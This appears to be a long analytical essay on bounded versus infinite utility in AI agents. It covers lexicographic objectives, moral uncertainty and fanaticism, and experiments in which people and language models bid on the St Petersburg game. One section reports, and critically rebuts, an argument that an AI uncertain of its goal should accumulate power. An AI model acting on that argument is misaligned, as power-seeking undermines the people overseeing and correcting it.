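Some tasks require a better memory rather than infinite rewards. Bowling and colleagues discuss a goal that requires an agent to act differently in two situations. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms, each with a lamp, and must turn on exactly one lamp. Its reward in each room depends only on what it does there. The rewards for the two correct behaviors, turning on only the first lamp or only the second, add up to the same total as the rewards for the two wrong ones, turning on both or neither, because each pair includes every possible action once. The correct behaviors therefore can't both score higher than the wrong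 ones, even with infinite rewards. The problem disappears if the robot remembers what it did in the first room and its reward can depend on that.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat reward numbers as a notation for preferences. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two sets of rewards mean the same thing if they produce the same preferences. On this view, an infinite reward is one way of expressing that an agent prefers any chance of one thing to any amount of another. There may be other ways to express this preference.

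### Ranked objectives

One alternative is to give the agent several finite rewards, ranked by priority, as in Hausner's theorem. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* applies this to a single, infinitely bad outcome. Every safe outcome gets the pair (0, its usual utility), and the disaster gets (−1, 0). The agent averages each number separately, then compares options by the first average and uses the second only to break ties.

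Suppose a robotic surgeon gives each operation two scores, −1 if the patient dies and a separate value for the benefit if the patient survives, and compares benefits only when the risks of death are equal. One operation has a 1% risk of death and a benefit of 10, and another has a 2% risk and a benefit of 1,000. Their average scores are (−0.01, 9.9) and (−0.02, 980), so the surgeon chooses the first. No benefit, however large, would make it accept a higher risk of death, although every number in the calculation is finite.

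In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) developed algorithms that learn ranked objectives. In one type, the agent keeps a separate estimate of future reward for each objective. It discards every action that falls noticeably short of the best on the top objective, then compares the remaining actions on the next objective, and so on. They proved that this method learns the best ranked behavior under certain conditions, including that every reward is bounded. An agent can therefore learn to treat one objective as infinitely more important than another without receiving an infinite reward. For Alexander's buttons, each blue reward could be 1 on the top objective and each red reward 1 on the lower one. If the agent planned far enough ahead, it would never switch to red.

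The guarantee covers what the agent eventually learns, but not its safety while it learns. To meet the proof's conditions, a surgeon would have to keep trying every action, including fatal ones, in every situation.

Combining ranked objectives into one reward is harder. Skalse and Abate proved that a single reward can reproduce all of an agent's preferences over several objectives only if those preferences amount to a weighted sum. Ranked preferences don't amount to one, except in trivial cases. For example, if the reward is −1,000,000 for a death and 10 for relieving pain, the surgeon will accept almost a 1 in 100,000 risk of death to relieve pain. *LPPG-RL* (2025), which presents another method for learning ranked objectives, warns that extreme weights chosen by hand don't guarantee that an agent will keep to its higher priorities. A single reward may still be enough for one task in a known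 environment that doesn't change.

A badly designed reward can get even a simple ranking wrong. *EvoIdeator* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to generate scientific ideas and scores each idea on five main criteria and four lesser ones, worth one point each. An idea that meets at least four main criteria gets only its main points, and any other idea gets all its points, which provides more feedback early in training. An idea that meets three main criteria and all four lesser ones therefore scores 7, but an idea that meets all nine scores 5. Giving 5 points for each main criterion and 1 for each lesser one would ensure that an idea meeting more main criteria always scores higher, without any infinite rewards, because the lesser criteria add at most 4 points.

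Methods for learning ranked objectives still have practical problems. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) report in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods sometimes failed to reach the goal, and they propose fixes. *LexiSafe* (2026), which ranks safety above reward for agents that learn from stored data, describes this use of ranked objectives as "nascent and severely understudied."

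A hospital might not want a strict ranking of objectives. A surgeon that put survival above everything else would leave a patient in severe pain to avoid a one-in-a-billion increase in the risk of death. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* acknowledges that ranked objectives suit only goals that people wouldn't trade off against each other, and that such goals may be less common in practice. A large finite penalty for death may match the hospital's preferences better than an infinite one.

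### How the forecast looks now

In 2020, Alexander suggested that real-valued rewards might explain why almost two decades of reinforcement learning research had, according to a 2008 observation, produced little sign of progress toward AGI. Developers have since used finite numerical rewards in training language models that can write down formal theories, argue about the theories' strength and explain why an agent should keep pressing the blue button. The models may do these things badly, but Alexander required only that an AGI be able to understand and attempt such tasks.

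His forecast could still come true. Developers also train these models to predict text and to give answers that people prefer, so if one became an AGI, traditional reinforcement learning wouldn't have produced it alone. But finite rewards haven't stopped these models from attempting his tasks, which makes his reason for the forecast now look weak.

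## Can doubt about its own goal make an agent care?

The satiable agent knows its own utility function, so it can be certain that no outcome has infinite utility for it. An agent that isn't sure what it ought to pursue may lack that certainty. Several of Lučiūnas's later posts argue from this kind of doubt. In *orthogonality thesis is wrong*, he writes that we don't know whether there is a "rational goal", one that follows from logic alone without anyone choosing it. He argues that until an agent finds out, its best fallback is to seek power, which would help with whatever goal turned out to be right.

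### Cups until midnight

*Terminal goal vs Intelligence* describes a hypothetical agent that wants to make cups but knows that its goal will change to making paperclips on New Year's Eve. Its only available action is to start a paperclip factory. Lučiūnas thinks an intelligent agent would start the factory now. He says intelligence is the ability to bring about desired outcomes, and the agent knows that it will soon desire paperclips.

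If starting the factory early doesn't reduce the number of cups, the agent may start it at any time. A critic made this point in the comments on *Alignment is not intelligent*. But if starting early means making one cup fewer, the agent would wait until its goal changed, even if the delay meant that its future self would have a million fewer paperclips.

The same critic compared two people whose desires could change. One hates chocolate but knows she'll love it tomorrow. She can sensibly start collecting it today because she already wants to enjoy herself tomorrow. The other is kind but has a 1% risk of becoming a violent psychopath. He won't record where people live in case he later wants to torture them, and he might even warn them about himself. Lučiūnas replied that it would be reasonable to try to prevent the change but also to order some torture equipment in case that failed, which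 few people would accept as a requirement of intelligence.

Another commenter suggested describing the cup-maker as having a single, unchanging goal of making cups until the new year and paperclips afterward. An agent with that goal would prepare the factory in advance. Lučiūnas's answer may seem obvious because his example is easy to read this way.

### Valuable, worthless or unknown

He has a better argument about values an agent hasn't discovered yet. He thinks the agent should sort things into valuable, not valuable and unknown. A traveler who finds a mysterious object might carry it for a while, because learning what it does could be worth the extra weight. Similarly, there may be things much more important than cups, and an agent that only makes cups would never find them.

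The traveler already has a way to judge what she learns, such as whether the object helps her on her journey. The bridge agent also has a way to judge what it learns, but by that standard, discoveries about objective value are worthless. Suppose the agent could spend some of its budget on moral philosophy, which would lower the bridge's chance of standing from 97% to 96%. The research would lower the agent's expected utility by 0.01, with no offsetting benefit, because nothing it discovered would change its utilities.

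Lučiūnas also considers an agent with no goal. He argues that it should gather power to prepare for preferences it might acquire later. When he put this argument to Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, Claude asked why an agent without goals would care about its future preferences, though it later conceded the argument. Lučiūnas answered that the concern arises from uncertainty about the future. But uncertainty alone doesn't make one outcome better than another, so it can't give this agent a reason to prepare.

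His argument requires an agent whose present goal refers to something it has not yet discovered. People could build such an agent by having it learn what they want, or by instructing it to do whatever is objectively right.

### Learning what the council wants

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey proposed giving an agent a set of possible utility functions instead of one. The agent uses its experience to estimate the probability that each function is the right one. To evaluate an action, it calculates the action's expected utility under each function, multiplies that by the function's probability, and adds the results.

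*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) describes a game for a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The robot has to infer what earns the reward from the person's behavior, and the person has a reason to act in ways that teach the robot.

Suppose a learning agent of this kind maintains the bridge and must work out what the town council wants. If every utility function it considers runs from 0 to 1, none can make an infinite outcome worth more than 1. The agent can be very unsure what the council wants and still have no reason to pursue infinite outcomes.

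Now suppose its designers include the hypothesis that the council wants as many happy people as possible and values each at 1, up to a total of 10^15. The learner gives this hypothesis a probability of one in a billion and assigns the rest to the hypothesis that the council only wants the bridge to stand. The happiness hypothesis can contribute up to 10^−9 × 10^15 = 1,000,000 to an action's expected utility, while the bridge hypothesis can contribute at most 1.

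The stranger returns and asks for the whole repair budget in exchange for a one-in-a-thousand chance of creating 10^15 happy people. The last two columns show the learner's overall expected utility, first with the numbers as they stand and then with both hypotheses running from 0 to 1:

| Plan | If the council wants the bridge | If the council wants happy people | Overall, as they stand | Overall, from 0 to 1 |
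|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the cables | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pay the stranger | 0.70 | 10^12 | About 1,000.70 | About 0.70 |

With the original numbers, the learner pays the stranger. It could ask the council first, but that might not save the bridge. The learner would keep its money only if the council's answer made the happiness hypothesis about 3,700 times less likely.

### Putting rival goals on one scale

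Dividing every utility in the happiness hypothesis by 10^15 makes its best outcome worth 1. The hypothesis can then contribute at most a billionth, so the learner replaces the cables.

An agent certain of the happiness hypothesis would behave the same before and after this change, because dividing all its utilities by the same positive number doesn't affect its preferences. The scale matters only when an agent combines several hypotheses. Watching the council may not reveal the right scale, since the same choices fit both versions of the hypothesis. Some learning methods assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so the scale affects those methods' predictions. But a person's error rate doesn't obviously measure how much one possible goal matters compared with another.

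The learner can still change its mind after rescaling. If the council convinced it that the happiness hypothesis was 90% likely, it would pay any stranger who had more than a 3% chance of creating all 10^15 people.

This method doesn't work if a hypothesis includes infinite utility. Suppose the learner gives one chance in a billion to the hypothesis that the council values endless happiness above any finite good, at any positive probability. Dividing ∞ by 10^15, or by any other finite number, still gives ∞. The designers could set endless happiness to 1 instead, but they would then have to choose values for ordinary goods:

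- If a good meal is worth any real number above zero, a small enough chance of endless happiness is worth less than the meal, which contradicts the hypothesis. A meal worth 0.000001, for example, would be worth more than a one-in-a-billion chance.
- If all ordinary goods are worth zero, the hypothesis no longer ranks a good meal above a bad one.

So a scale of real numbers from 0 to 1 can't express the hypothesis. Division can't fit a hypothesis with finite but unbounded utilities to that scale either, because there is no largest utility to divide by.

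With surreal numbers, endless happiness can be worth 1 and ordinary goods an infinitesimal amount. The hypothesis still ranks endless happiness infinitely above ordinary goods, and it can contribute no more than a billionth. But the designers must then accept that a good meal matters infinitely less if this hypothesis is true than if an ordinary one is.

Designers can avoid the whole problem by giving the learner only hypotheses in which utility is bounded. But if the council really did assign something infinite utility, the learner could never find out, and would settle on whichever bounded hypothesis fit the council's behavior best.

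### Doing what is right

Designers who instruct an agent to do whatever is objectively right have less freedom to choose its hypotheses about its goal. Those hypotheses are moral theories, some of which appear to treat certain acts or outcomes as infinitely important. If the designers leave those theories out, they decide part of the question they wanted the agent to answer.

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) propose that people combine moral theories much as Dewey's agent combines utility functions. Each theory gives an option a degree of choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the moral reasons for choosing it. On their view, a person should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness.

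They illustrate the danger with a man called Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. Doug is 99% sure of utilitarianism, on which lying is better by 9.99 units. He gives the other 1% to an absolutist theory on which lying is never permissible. If this means that a lie is infinitely wrong, the expected choiceworthiness of lying is:

(0.99 × 9.99) + (0.01 × −∞) = −∞

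Doug would have to let ten people die because of a theory he thinks is almost certainly false. But he should also give some probability to a theory on which letting them die is infinitely wrong. Every option has some chance of being infinitely right and some chance of being infinitely wrong, so the calculation gives no answer.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord don't think Doug can avoid the problem by giving absolutism a probability of zero. For example, if all his intellectual peers came to accept it after long reflection, that would be some evidence for it. Their main reply is that people face the same problem when they are unsure about facts, such as whether heaven exists, and that whatever solves it there will probably solve it here too.

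Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that a bounded utility function may not protect an agent that is uncertain about its goal. Such a function limits how much any outcome can be worth to an ordinary agent. But an agent that maximizes expected choiceworthiness takes its values from the theories it considers. On some of these theories, each additional happy life matters as much as the last, without limit. If the agent gives any such theory a positive probability, enormous stakes can still dominate its decisions.

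### Matching a lie with a life

Doug's calculation assumes that a life is equally important on both theories, so lying has to be infinitely wrong on absolutism. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out that he could instead assume that lying is equally wrong on both. Saving a life would then have only an infinitesimal effect on choiceworthiness if absolutism is true, which is enough to break ties between options that involve the same number of lies.

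With this matching, lying to save ten people scores +99 on the more important scale if utilitarianism is true and −1 if absolutism is true. The authors find the original matching more intuitive but aren't certain of it, so they would have Doug divide his confidence in utilitarianism between the two. If he gives 1% to absolutism, he needs only about 0.01% confidence in the version of utilitarianism matched on lying for the calculation to favor the lie.

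The result still depends on how high the stakes can go. As Baker explains, if theories share a common scale, every theory has "amplifications", versions that rank options the same way but multiply the stakes. Suppose Doug gives 0.5% credence to a version of absolutism on which lying is a thousand times worse. He would then need about 5% credence in the version of utilitarianism matched on lying. He can't choose between the ordinary and amplified versions of absolutism by comparing their verdicts, since their verdicts are the same.

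*Moral Uncertainty* also suggests that absolutism may only rank options, without measuring how much worse one is than another. Doug could then use a voting method called the Borda rule, which gives an option points for each alternative it beats. With only two options, lying would get 99% of the vote and not lying 1%.

### Doubt about the decision rule

An agent could instead limit choiceworthiness after calculating it under each theory. Baker considers the formula 100 × tanh(x/100), where x is an option's choiceworthiness according to a theory. The formula hardly changes values near zero, and its result always stays between −100 and 100.

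Suppose an agent is 99.999% sure of a moderate theory and gives the remaining 0.001% to a fanatical one:

| Option | Score if the moderate theory is true | Score if the fanatical theory is true | Expected score | Expected score with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | About 10 | About 10 |
| B | 5 | 1,000,000 | About 15 | About 5 |

Without the limit, the agent follows a theory it considers almost certainly false. The limit makes it choose A instead, and would do so even if the fanatical theory gave B an infinite score.

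But the limit can make the agent ignore large differences in stakes. Suppose the agent has 49% confidence in a theory on which A is better by 100,000, and 51% confidence in a theory on which B is better by 10,000. The formula reduces both numbers to about 100, so the agent chooses B, even though A's advantage is ten times as large and almost as likely.

Baker also considers an agent that isn't sure it should use the limit. It might average over decision rules as it averages over moral theories. A rule without the limit could then give B an infinite score, and even a tiny probability that this rule is correct would make the agent fanatical again.

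One way to stop this is to deny that there is any higher rule for choosing between decision rules. On this view, an agent should follow the correct decision rule even if it doesn't know which one that is. This is easy to build into a machine, because a program can run one rule even if the agent seriously doubts it, though it may sound unhelpful to a person who wants advice.

### Betting on moral truth

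An agent told to do whatever is objectively right also has to consider that there may be no objective moral truths. Defenders of the "realist's wager" argue that it should act as if there are. If there aren't, they say, nothing matters, so the agent loses nothing by being wrong.

According to Tomasik's *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails*, Eliezer Yudkowsky held a version of this view about superintelligence in 1997. It made him want to bring about superintelligent machines as fast as possible, though he later decided this was badly misguided.

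*Against the normative realist's wager* tests the wager by imagining an angel called Martha who knows whether there are moral facts that don't reduce to facts about the natural world. If this kind of moral realism is true, Martha will give you $100. If it is false, she will burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive. Carlsmith would refuse this deal, although the wager's reasoning favors accepting it. For someone who thinks this realism is 1% likely, and that nothing matters if it is false, the deal has an expected gain of one dollar that matters, and the burning doesn't count as a loss.

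He adds that even if there are no truths about what matters, it doesn't follow that people ought to be indifferent to the children. People would be free to care about them, and most of them probably would. A reader objected that without such truths, wanting to help a trapped deer wouldn't support freeing it any more than it would support reading *Hamlet*. That may be right if "support" means giving a moral reason, but wanting to help would still move the person to free the deer.

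A less extreme wagerer gives 10% to realism, 1% to the view that things matter in a purely natural world, and 89% to nothing mattering. Martha now offers her two buttons. The red one saves one life if realism is true, and the blue one saves nine if it is false. The wagerer counts only lives that matter:

- Red: 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 lives
- Blue: 0.01 × 9 = 0.09 lives

She presses the red button, choosing a 10% chance of saving one person over a 90% chance of saving nine. If she also thinks that everything matters ten times as much under realism, she would press red even if blue saved 99 people. Carlsmith notes that once people adjust the stakes like this, they also have to consider views on which everything matters infinitely more, which is the same scaling problem the learner has.

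Tomasik argues that the wager may work for someone who cares only about moral truth, but that most people aren't like this. If the moral truth appeared in a book, he would read it out of interest and then keep doing what he felt most moved to do. O'Neill (2023) concludes in *A Normativity Wager for Skeptics* that a reworked wager could motivate a skeptic to try to follow any reasons she might have. The bridge agent wouldn't try, because following such reasons isn't part of its goal.

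The wager might persuade an agent that cares only about doing what is objectively right. The agent's designers could make it refuse Martha's deal by also giving it a goal that doesn't depend on moral truth, such as not burning people.

### Choices for the designers

The learner's behavior depends heavily on the rule its designers choose for combining hypotheses. In the table, the learner still assigns the happiness hypothesis a probability of one in a billion. In the last column, the stranger offers a one-in-a-thousand chance of endless happiness, which has infinite utility under that hypothesis.

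| Rule | If utilities reach 10^15 | If one utility is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| Use the numbers as they stand | Pays the stranger | Pays the stranger |
| Put each hypothesis on a scale from 0 to 1 | Replaces the cables | Impossible with real numbers |
| Limit each hypothesis's score to 100 | Replaces the cables | Replaces the cables |
| Follow only the most likely hypothesis | Replaces the cables | Replaces the cables |

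Giving every hypothesis the same scale is a problem when the stakes really differ. Baker imagines someone divided equally between Peter Singer's demanding view of our duty to help people in poverty and Dudeism, a religion modeled on a character in *The Big Lebowski*, which teaches people to take it easy. Putting both views on the same scale makes bowling count as much as saving lives.

An agent that follows only its most likely hypothesis doesn't have to compare stakes across hypotheses, but if that hypothesis has a 51% probability, the agent would ignore a 49% chance of disaster. Another proposal is to imagine a parliament in which each hypothesis has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do. Baker considers it an advantage that neither approach is fanatical.

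Using the numbers as they stand is also a choice, even if nobody makes it deliberately, and it leads the agent to favor whichever hypothesis someone happened to write with the largest numbers.

Designers also have to decide what the agent does when its calculation has no answer. In standard computer arithmetic, ∞ − ∞ gives a special value called "not a number", which never counts as greater than another value. Suppose a program starts with the first action on its list and switches only when another scores higher. If every score is "not a number", the program will never switch, and the agent will take the first action listed.

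## How do people and today's AI systems treat these outcomes?

In experiments, people typically offer less than two dollars to play the St Petersburg game, whose expected payoff is infinite. This suggests that understanding an infinite payoff isn't enough to make an agent pursue it.

### What people pay to play

In *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, Hayden and Platt (2009) offered the game to 20 students at Duke University for real money. Their version started with a prize of $1 instead of $2. A week in advance, they gave each student $5 or $10 so that the students would feel they were betting their own money. The median bid was $1.75. All the students correctly stated the chance of winning each prize from $1 to $64, so they understood the odds.

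Another 220 people said what they would pay to play a hypothetical game. Their median bid was $1.50. Sixty-eight of them offered exactly $1, 14 refused to play at any price, and only 56 offered more than $2. The highest bid was $50,000.

These bids are lower than Daniel Bernoulli's explanation implies. If utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, someone with $1,000 should pay about $6 for this version of the game.

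Capping the prizes hardly changed the bids. The expected winnings rise from $2.50 with a cap of $8 to $8.50 with a cap of $32,768, but typical bids were $1.50 or $2 under every cap. People seem to have paid little attention to any prize above a few dollars, so we can learn little from their bids about how they would value an enormous one.

Hayden and Platt think people judge the game by its median payoff, which falls between $1 and $2 because half of all games pay $1 and the other half pay $2 or more. This fits their finding that people offered a series of 10, 100 or 1,000 games bid more per game for longer series. A long series is likely to include at least one large prize, which raises the median winnings per game. Hayden and Platt don't claim that people use the median for other kinds of gambles.

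They also argue that the game's expected value is undefined, so any bid is consistent with theory. By the usual definition, however, the expected value is infinite.

Some people's explanations suggest that they understood the mathematics but didn't base their bids on it. One person who bid $1.50 wrote that a completely rational person would pay anything to play, and attributed the low bid to risk aversion. Of the 254 comments Hayden and Platt collected, 41% were about the chance of getting a particular result, such as breaking even. Only about 3% mentioned the declining value of extra money, and another 3% expressed doubt that the game was genuine or that anyone could pay the largest prizes.

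Expertise doesn't seem to make people bid like maximizers of expected value either. Bottom, Bontempo and Holtgrave (1989), in *Experts, Novices, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, found that experts and novices both bid as if they were using the simple shortcut of assuming that the first heads will come on the second toss, as it does on average, and bidding the prize for that.

### Refusing smaller games

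People also turn down versions of the game in which nothing is infinite or even very large. In *On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries* (2008), Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt offered 30 people in Magdeburg, Germany, nine games with limits of one to nine tosses. A game paid €2 if the first heads came on the first toss, €4 on the second, and so on, but nothing if no heads came within the limit. Each game cost 25 cents less than its expected winnings. The players used their own money, and one of each player's nine decisions, chosen at random, was carried out.

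| Maximum number of tosses | Price | Largest prize | Share of people who accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0.75 | €2 | 87% |
| 3 | €2.75 | €8 | 80% |
| 5 | €4.75 | €32 | 53% |
| 7 | €6.75 | €128 | 27% |
| 9 | €8.75 | €512 | 17% |

Someone who maximized expected winnings would have accepted all nine games, but 26 of the 30 people refused at least one. In the nine-toss game, a player has about an 88% chance of losing money and one chance in 512 of winning €512. Most people would rather keep their €8.75, and ordinary caution about a few euros is enough to explain that, without any special attitude to infinity.

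People may have refused because they ignore small probabilities. Cox, Kroll and colleagues tested this explanation in a follow-up study, *The St. Petersburg Paradox Despite Risk-seeking Preferences*, by turning the prizes into losses. In the nine-toss game, for example, they offered students €9 to play, but a student who played had to pay back €2, €4 or more, up to €512, depending on when the first heads came. The average repayment is €9, so the game is fair. Someone who ignored the less than 1.4% chance that the first heads would come on one of the last three tosses would expect to repay only €6 on average, and would see the game as a bargain.

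The students did the opposite, refusing more often as the limit on tosses rose. This suggests they noticed the small chance of a large loss. But only 15 students took part, and people willing to risk losing money in an experiment may not be typical.

Another experiment in the same study used waiting time instead of money. Students who played risked sitting in a laboratory cabin without books or phones. A separate group had been willing to take risks with waiting times in simpler choices, but Cox and colleagues report that people treated the St Petersburg games much as they had when the stakes were money.

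### Most people or a reflective few?

None of these experiments offered an infinite outcome. Money also becomes less useful as a person gets more of it, so someone could bid little to play the St Petersburg game and still think every additional happy life matters equally. Judgments about human extinction are a better test, because extinction would prevent all future human lives.

Suppose one catastrophe kills nearly everyone but humanity recovers, and another kills everyone. The second causes slightly more deaths, but it also prevents all future generations. Someone who adds up lives without limit would probably think the second catastrophe far worse. In *The psychology of existential risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 2,507 people in Britain and the United States about cases like these. Participants thought people should prevent human extinction, but they didn't think it was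 uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that humanity barely survived.

In a blog post about the study, Schubert notes that many researchers who work on threats to humanity's survival think extinction would be much worse. The disagreement may arise partly because immediate deaths, which are nearly as numerous in either catastrophe, come to mind more easily than people who will never be born. Some participants might agree with the researchers after thinking for longer.

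Even philosophers who accept fanaticism may do so because of arguments that go against their intuitions. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* admits that his own intuition is against funding the positronium research instead of the malaria charity. It adds that expected value theory would still favor the research if the malaria donation could save a billion lives.

Most people therefore don't seem to have an overriding concern for infinite outcomes, though a few seem to reach one through argument. Religion may be an exception, since many people believe in endless life after death and none of these studies measured how much that belief affects their choices. But believing in an endless afterlife doesn't require anyone to give up every finite good for the smallest improvement in their chance of reaching it.

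### How AI designs limit reward

Many AI systems learn from rewards, and if a system could run forever, its total reward might be infinite. Designers have several ways to avoid this.

The most common is to discount future rewards. With a discount of 0.99, each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.99. If the agent can get at most 1 per step, the largest possible total is:

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

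With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, of its full value. If each reward is at most 1, all the rewards after that point add at most about 0.004 to the total, even if they continue forever. An agent that maximizes this total therefore has little reason to care whether its rewards last forever or stop after 1,000 steps.

Discounting keeps the total reward finite only if the rewards don't grow too fast. If the reward doubled at every step and the discount factor were 0.99, each discounted reward would be 1.98 times the one before, and the total would be infinite. A single infinite reward would also remain infinite after any delay.

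Designers can also divide the agent's experience into episodes of fixed length. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the agent can get a reward of at most 1 per step, its total reward can't exceed 1,000. Nothing that happens after the episode ends affects that total, just as nothing after January 1, 2040, affects the bridge agent's utility.

Clipping limits the size of each reward. DeepMind's early Atari-playing program, for example, counted every gain in points as 1 and every loss as −1. For an agent with this rule, a St Petersburg game is worth 1, because prizes of $2 and $1 trillion both count as 1.

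Some designs use the average reward per step over the long run instead of the total. The table compares how the different methods value two sequences of rewards:

| Method | A reward of 1 at every step, forever | A single reward of 1,000,000 on the first step, then nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Discount of 0.99 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Episodes of 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Clipping at 1, without a discount | ∞ | 1 |
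| Clipping at 1, with a discount of 0.99 | 100 | 1 |
| Average reward | 1 | 0 |

Clipping limits the size of each reward, but it needs a discount or a time limit to keep the total finite. If designers use only a discount or a time limit, a single large enough reward can still dominate the total. Designers often combine clipping with a limit on how far ahead the agent looks.

Average reward is a finite number, but its drawback is that no finite stretch of time affects it. Suppose an agent must choose between two plans. The first gives a reward of 1 at each of the next million steps and 0.5 at every step afterward. The second gives nothing for a million steps and then 0.5 forever, with a one-in-a-billion chance of 0.6 forever instead. The first plan has a long-run average of 0.5 and the second has an expected average of 0.5000000001, so an agent that maximizes average reward would give up a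 million steps of full reward for the one-in-a-billion chance.

An agent that really maximized its long-run average would therefore be fanatical about the infinite future, even though its utility is bounded. A practical version may not behave this way, because it has to estimate the average from finite experience.

### AIXI and unlimited computing power

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter also built these limits into AIXI, his model of an agent with unlimited computing power, so a lack of computing power isn't the only reason to use them. AIXI's rewards stay within a fixed range, and it has either a fixed lifetime or a discount on future rewards.

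Like de Blanc's agent, AIXI gives a positive weight to every computable environment, and the weights sum to at most 1. If AIXI's discounted rewards can't total more than 100 in any environment, its expected total can't exceed 100. An environment with a weight of 2^−1000 can contribute at most about 10^−299 to that expected total, even if a mugger in it controls 3^^^^3 lives.

So AIXI can consider the same strange hypotheses as de Blanc's agent and still compare its options. Hutter assumes that rewards are limited, so AIXI doesn't prove that a very intelligent agent would have bounded utility. But it does show that a well-defined agent can predict and plan extraordinarily well without ever expecting an infinite reward.

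### Training language models

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 13.8 if it was one in a million. The penalty has no upper limit, and it would be infinite if the probability were zero. But the standard method of calculating the probabilities never gives exactly zero, so every penalty is finite. Developers use the penalties to adjust the model during training, and the model doesn't weigh them as payoffs when it answers a question.

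Later, developers often train models on people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate program, called a reward model, learns to score answers. Under a common formula, if one answer scores d points more than another, the predicted probability that people prefer it is 1/(1 + e^−d). A gap of 2 points gives a probability of 88%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%.

If people preferred one answer every time, a larger gap between the scores would always fit slightly better, so no finite gap would fit perfectly. This is one of the few places where an infinite value could appear in ordinary training. But the developers stop after a finite number of adjustments, so the scores stay finite.

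For tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming, a typical reward is 1 if the model's solution passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Each attempt eventually ends, so the rewards for any task are finite.

### Language models play the St Petersburg game

In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the St Petersburg game to 28 language models released between December 2024 and April 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers described the game with a smallest prize of $2, asked each model for the most it would pay to play each time, and told it to reply with only a dollar amount.

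They asked each model 10 times at a temperature of 0, which makes its answers as predictable as possible, and 30 times at a higher temperature (usually 0.7), which makes them vary more. They took each model's median bid. At the lower temperature, 25 of the 28 models made finite bids, and the median was $20. At the higher temperature, 26 made finite bids, and the median was $10. These medians are 5 to 10 times the smallest prize, compared with about 1.5 times for the people in Hayden and Platt's survey.

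The models bid low even though they could calculate the game's expected value. Huang and colleagues excluded any that failed to work it out. In another version, they asked each model to state the expected value before bidding, and 23 of the 28 still made finite bids.

However, the prompt may have strongly influenced these numbers. It gave "10, 20, 100, etc." as examples of suitable answers, and the median bids were $10 and $20. Its instruction to give a "specific number" may also have made models less likely to answer that they would pay any amount. A model that bids $10 could be repeating one of the examples or imitating what people usually say.

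The models' answers to other versions of the game were much less like people's. In one version, the game stopped after 20 tosses and paid 2^20 dollars, about $1 million, if all of them were tails. This version has an expected value of $21. At the higher temperature, Huang and colleagues classed 26 of the 28 models as following the mathematics, which here mainly meant bidding exactly $21. The original game always pays at least as much as the capped one, and more if the first 20 tosses are tails, so the models that bid $10 for the original and $21 for the capped game offered more for the worse game.

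In another version, the model had $10,000 and could play 100 times at a fixed price. At the higher temperature, 13 of the 28 models bid $100 a game, which would take all their money over 100 games. A player who paid this would have less than a 2% chance of getting the $10,000 back. The same models might look cautious when asked about a single game, so a finite bid in one version doesn't mean a model will refuse long shots in general.

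The later stages of training may explain some of the caution. Huang and colleagues compared three Qwen models with versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. At the lower temperature, the instruction-trained versions bid less in 25 of 48 comparisons, the same in 18 and more in 5. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because it comes from only three pairs of models, all from one family.

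### Ordinary gambles

Many recent models follow expected value closely when the stakes are small. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) describes experiments in which models chose between a gamble and a certain amount. The table shows how often four of them chose the gamble:

| Model | When the gamble had the higher expected value | When it had the lower expected value | When the two were equal |
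|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 3% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 6% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 11% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 54% | 57% |

Three of these models usually chose the option with the higher expected value and tended to choose the certain option when the expected values were equal. GPT-4o mini often took the gamble even when it was the worse choice.

*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found a similar preference for certainty in OpenAI's models. In one example, a model could choose half a unit for certain, a 50% chance of one unit or a 25% chance of two. All three options have an expected value of 0.5, and the model correctly concluded that a decision maker who cared only about expected value would be indifferent. When the experimenter made the models choose in problems like this, they tended to avoid variance, although nobody had told them to.

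An agent with a small preference for certainty would refuse some long shots that have the same expected value as a sure payoff, but it could still accept a long shot with a vastly higher expected value. Testing whether a language model would do so requires offering it very small chances of very large payoffs, and there seems to be no sound published experiment that gives language models Pascal's wager or Pascal's mugging.

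### Inferring a model's utilities

Researchers can also estimate a model's utilities by asking it to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then finding the numbers that best fit its answers. This can show whether its choices form a consistent ranking, but it can't detect an infinite utility, because the fitted numbers are always finite. Any finite list of outcomes will also have a highest number, even if the model's preferences have no upper limit.

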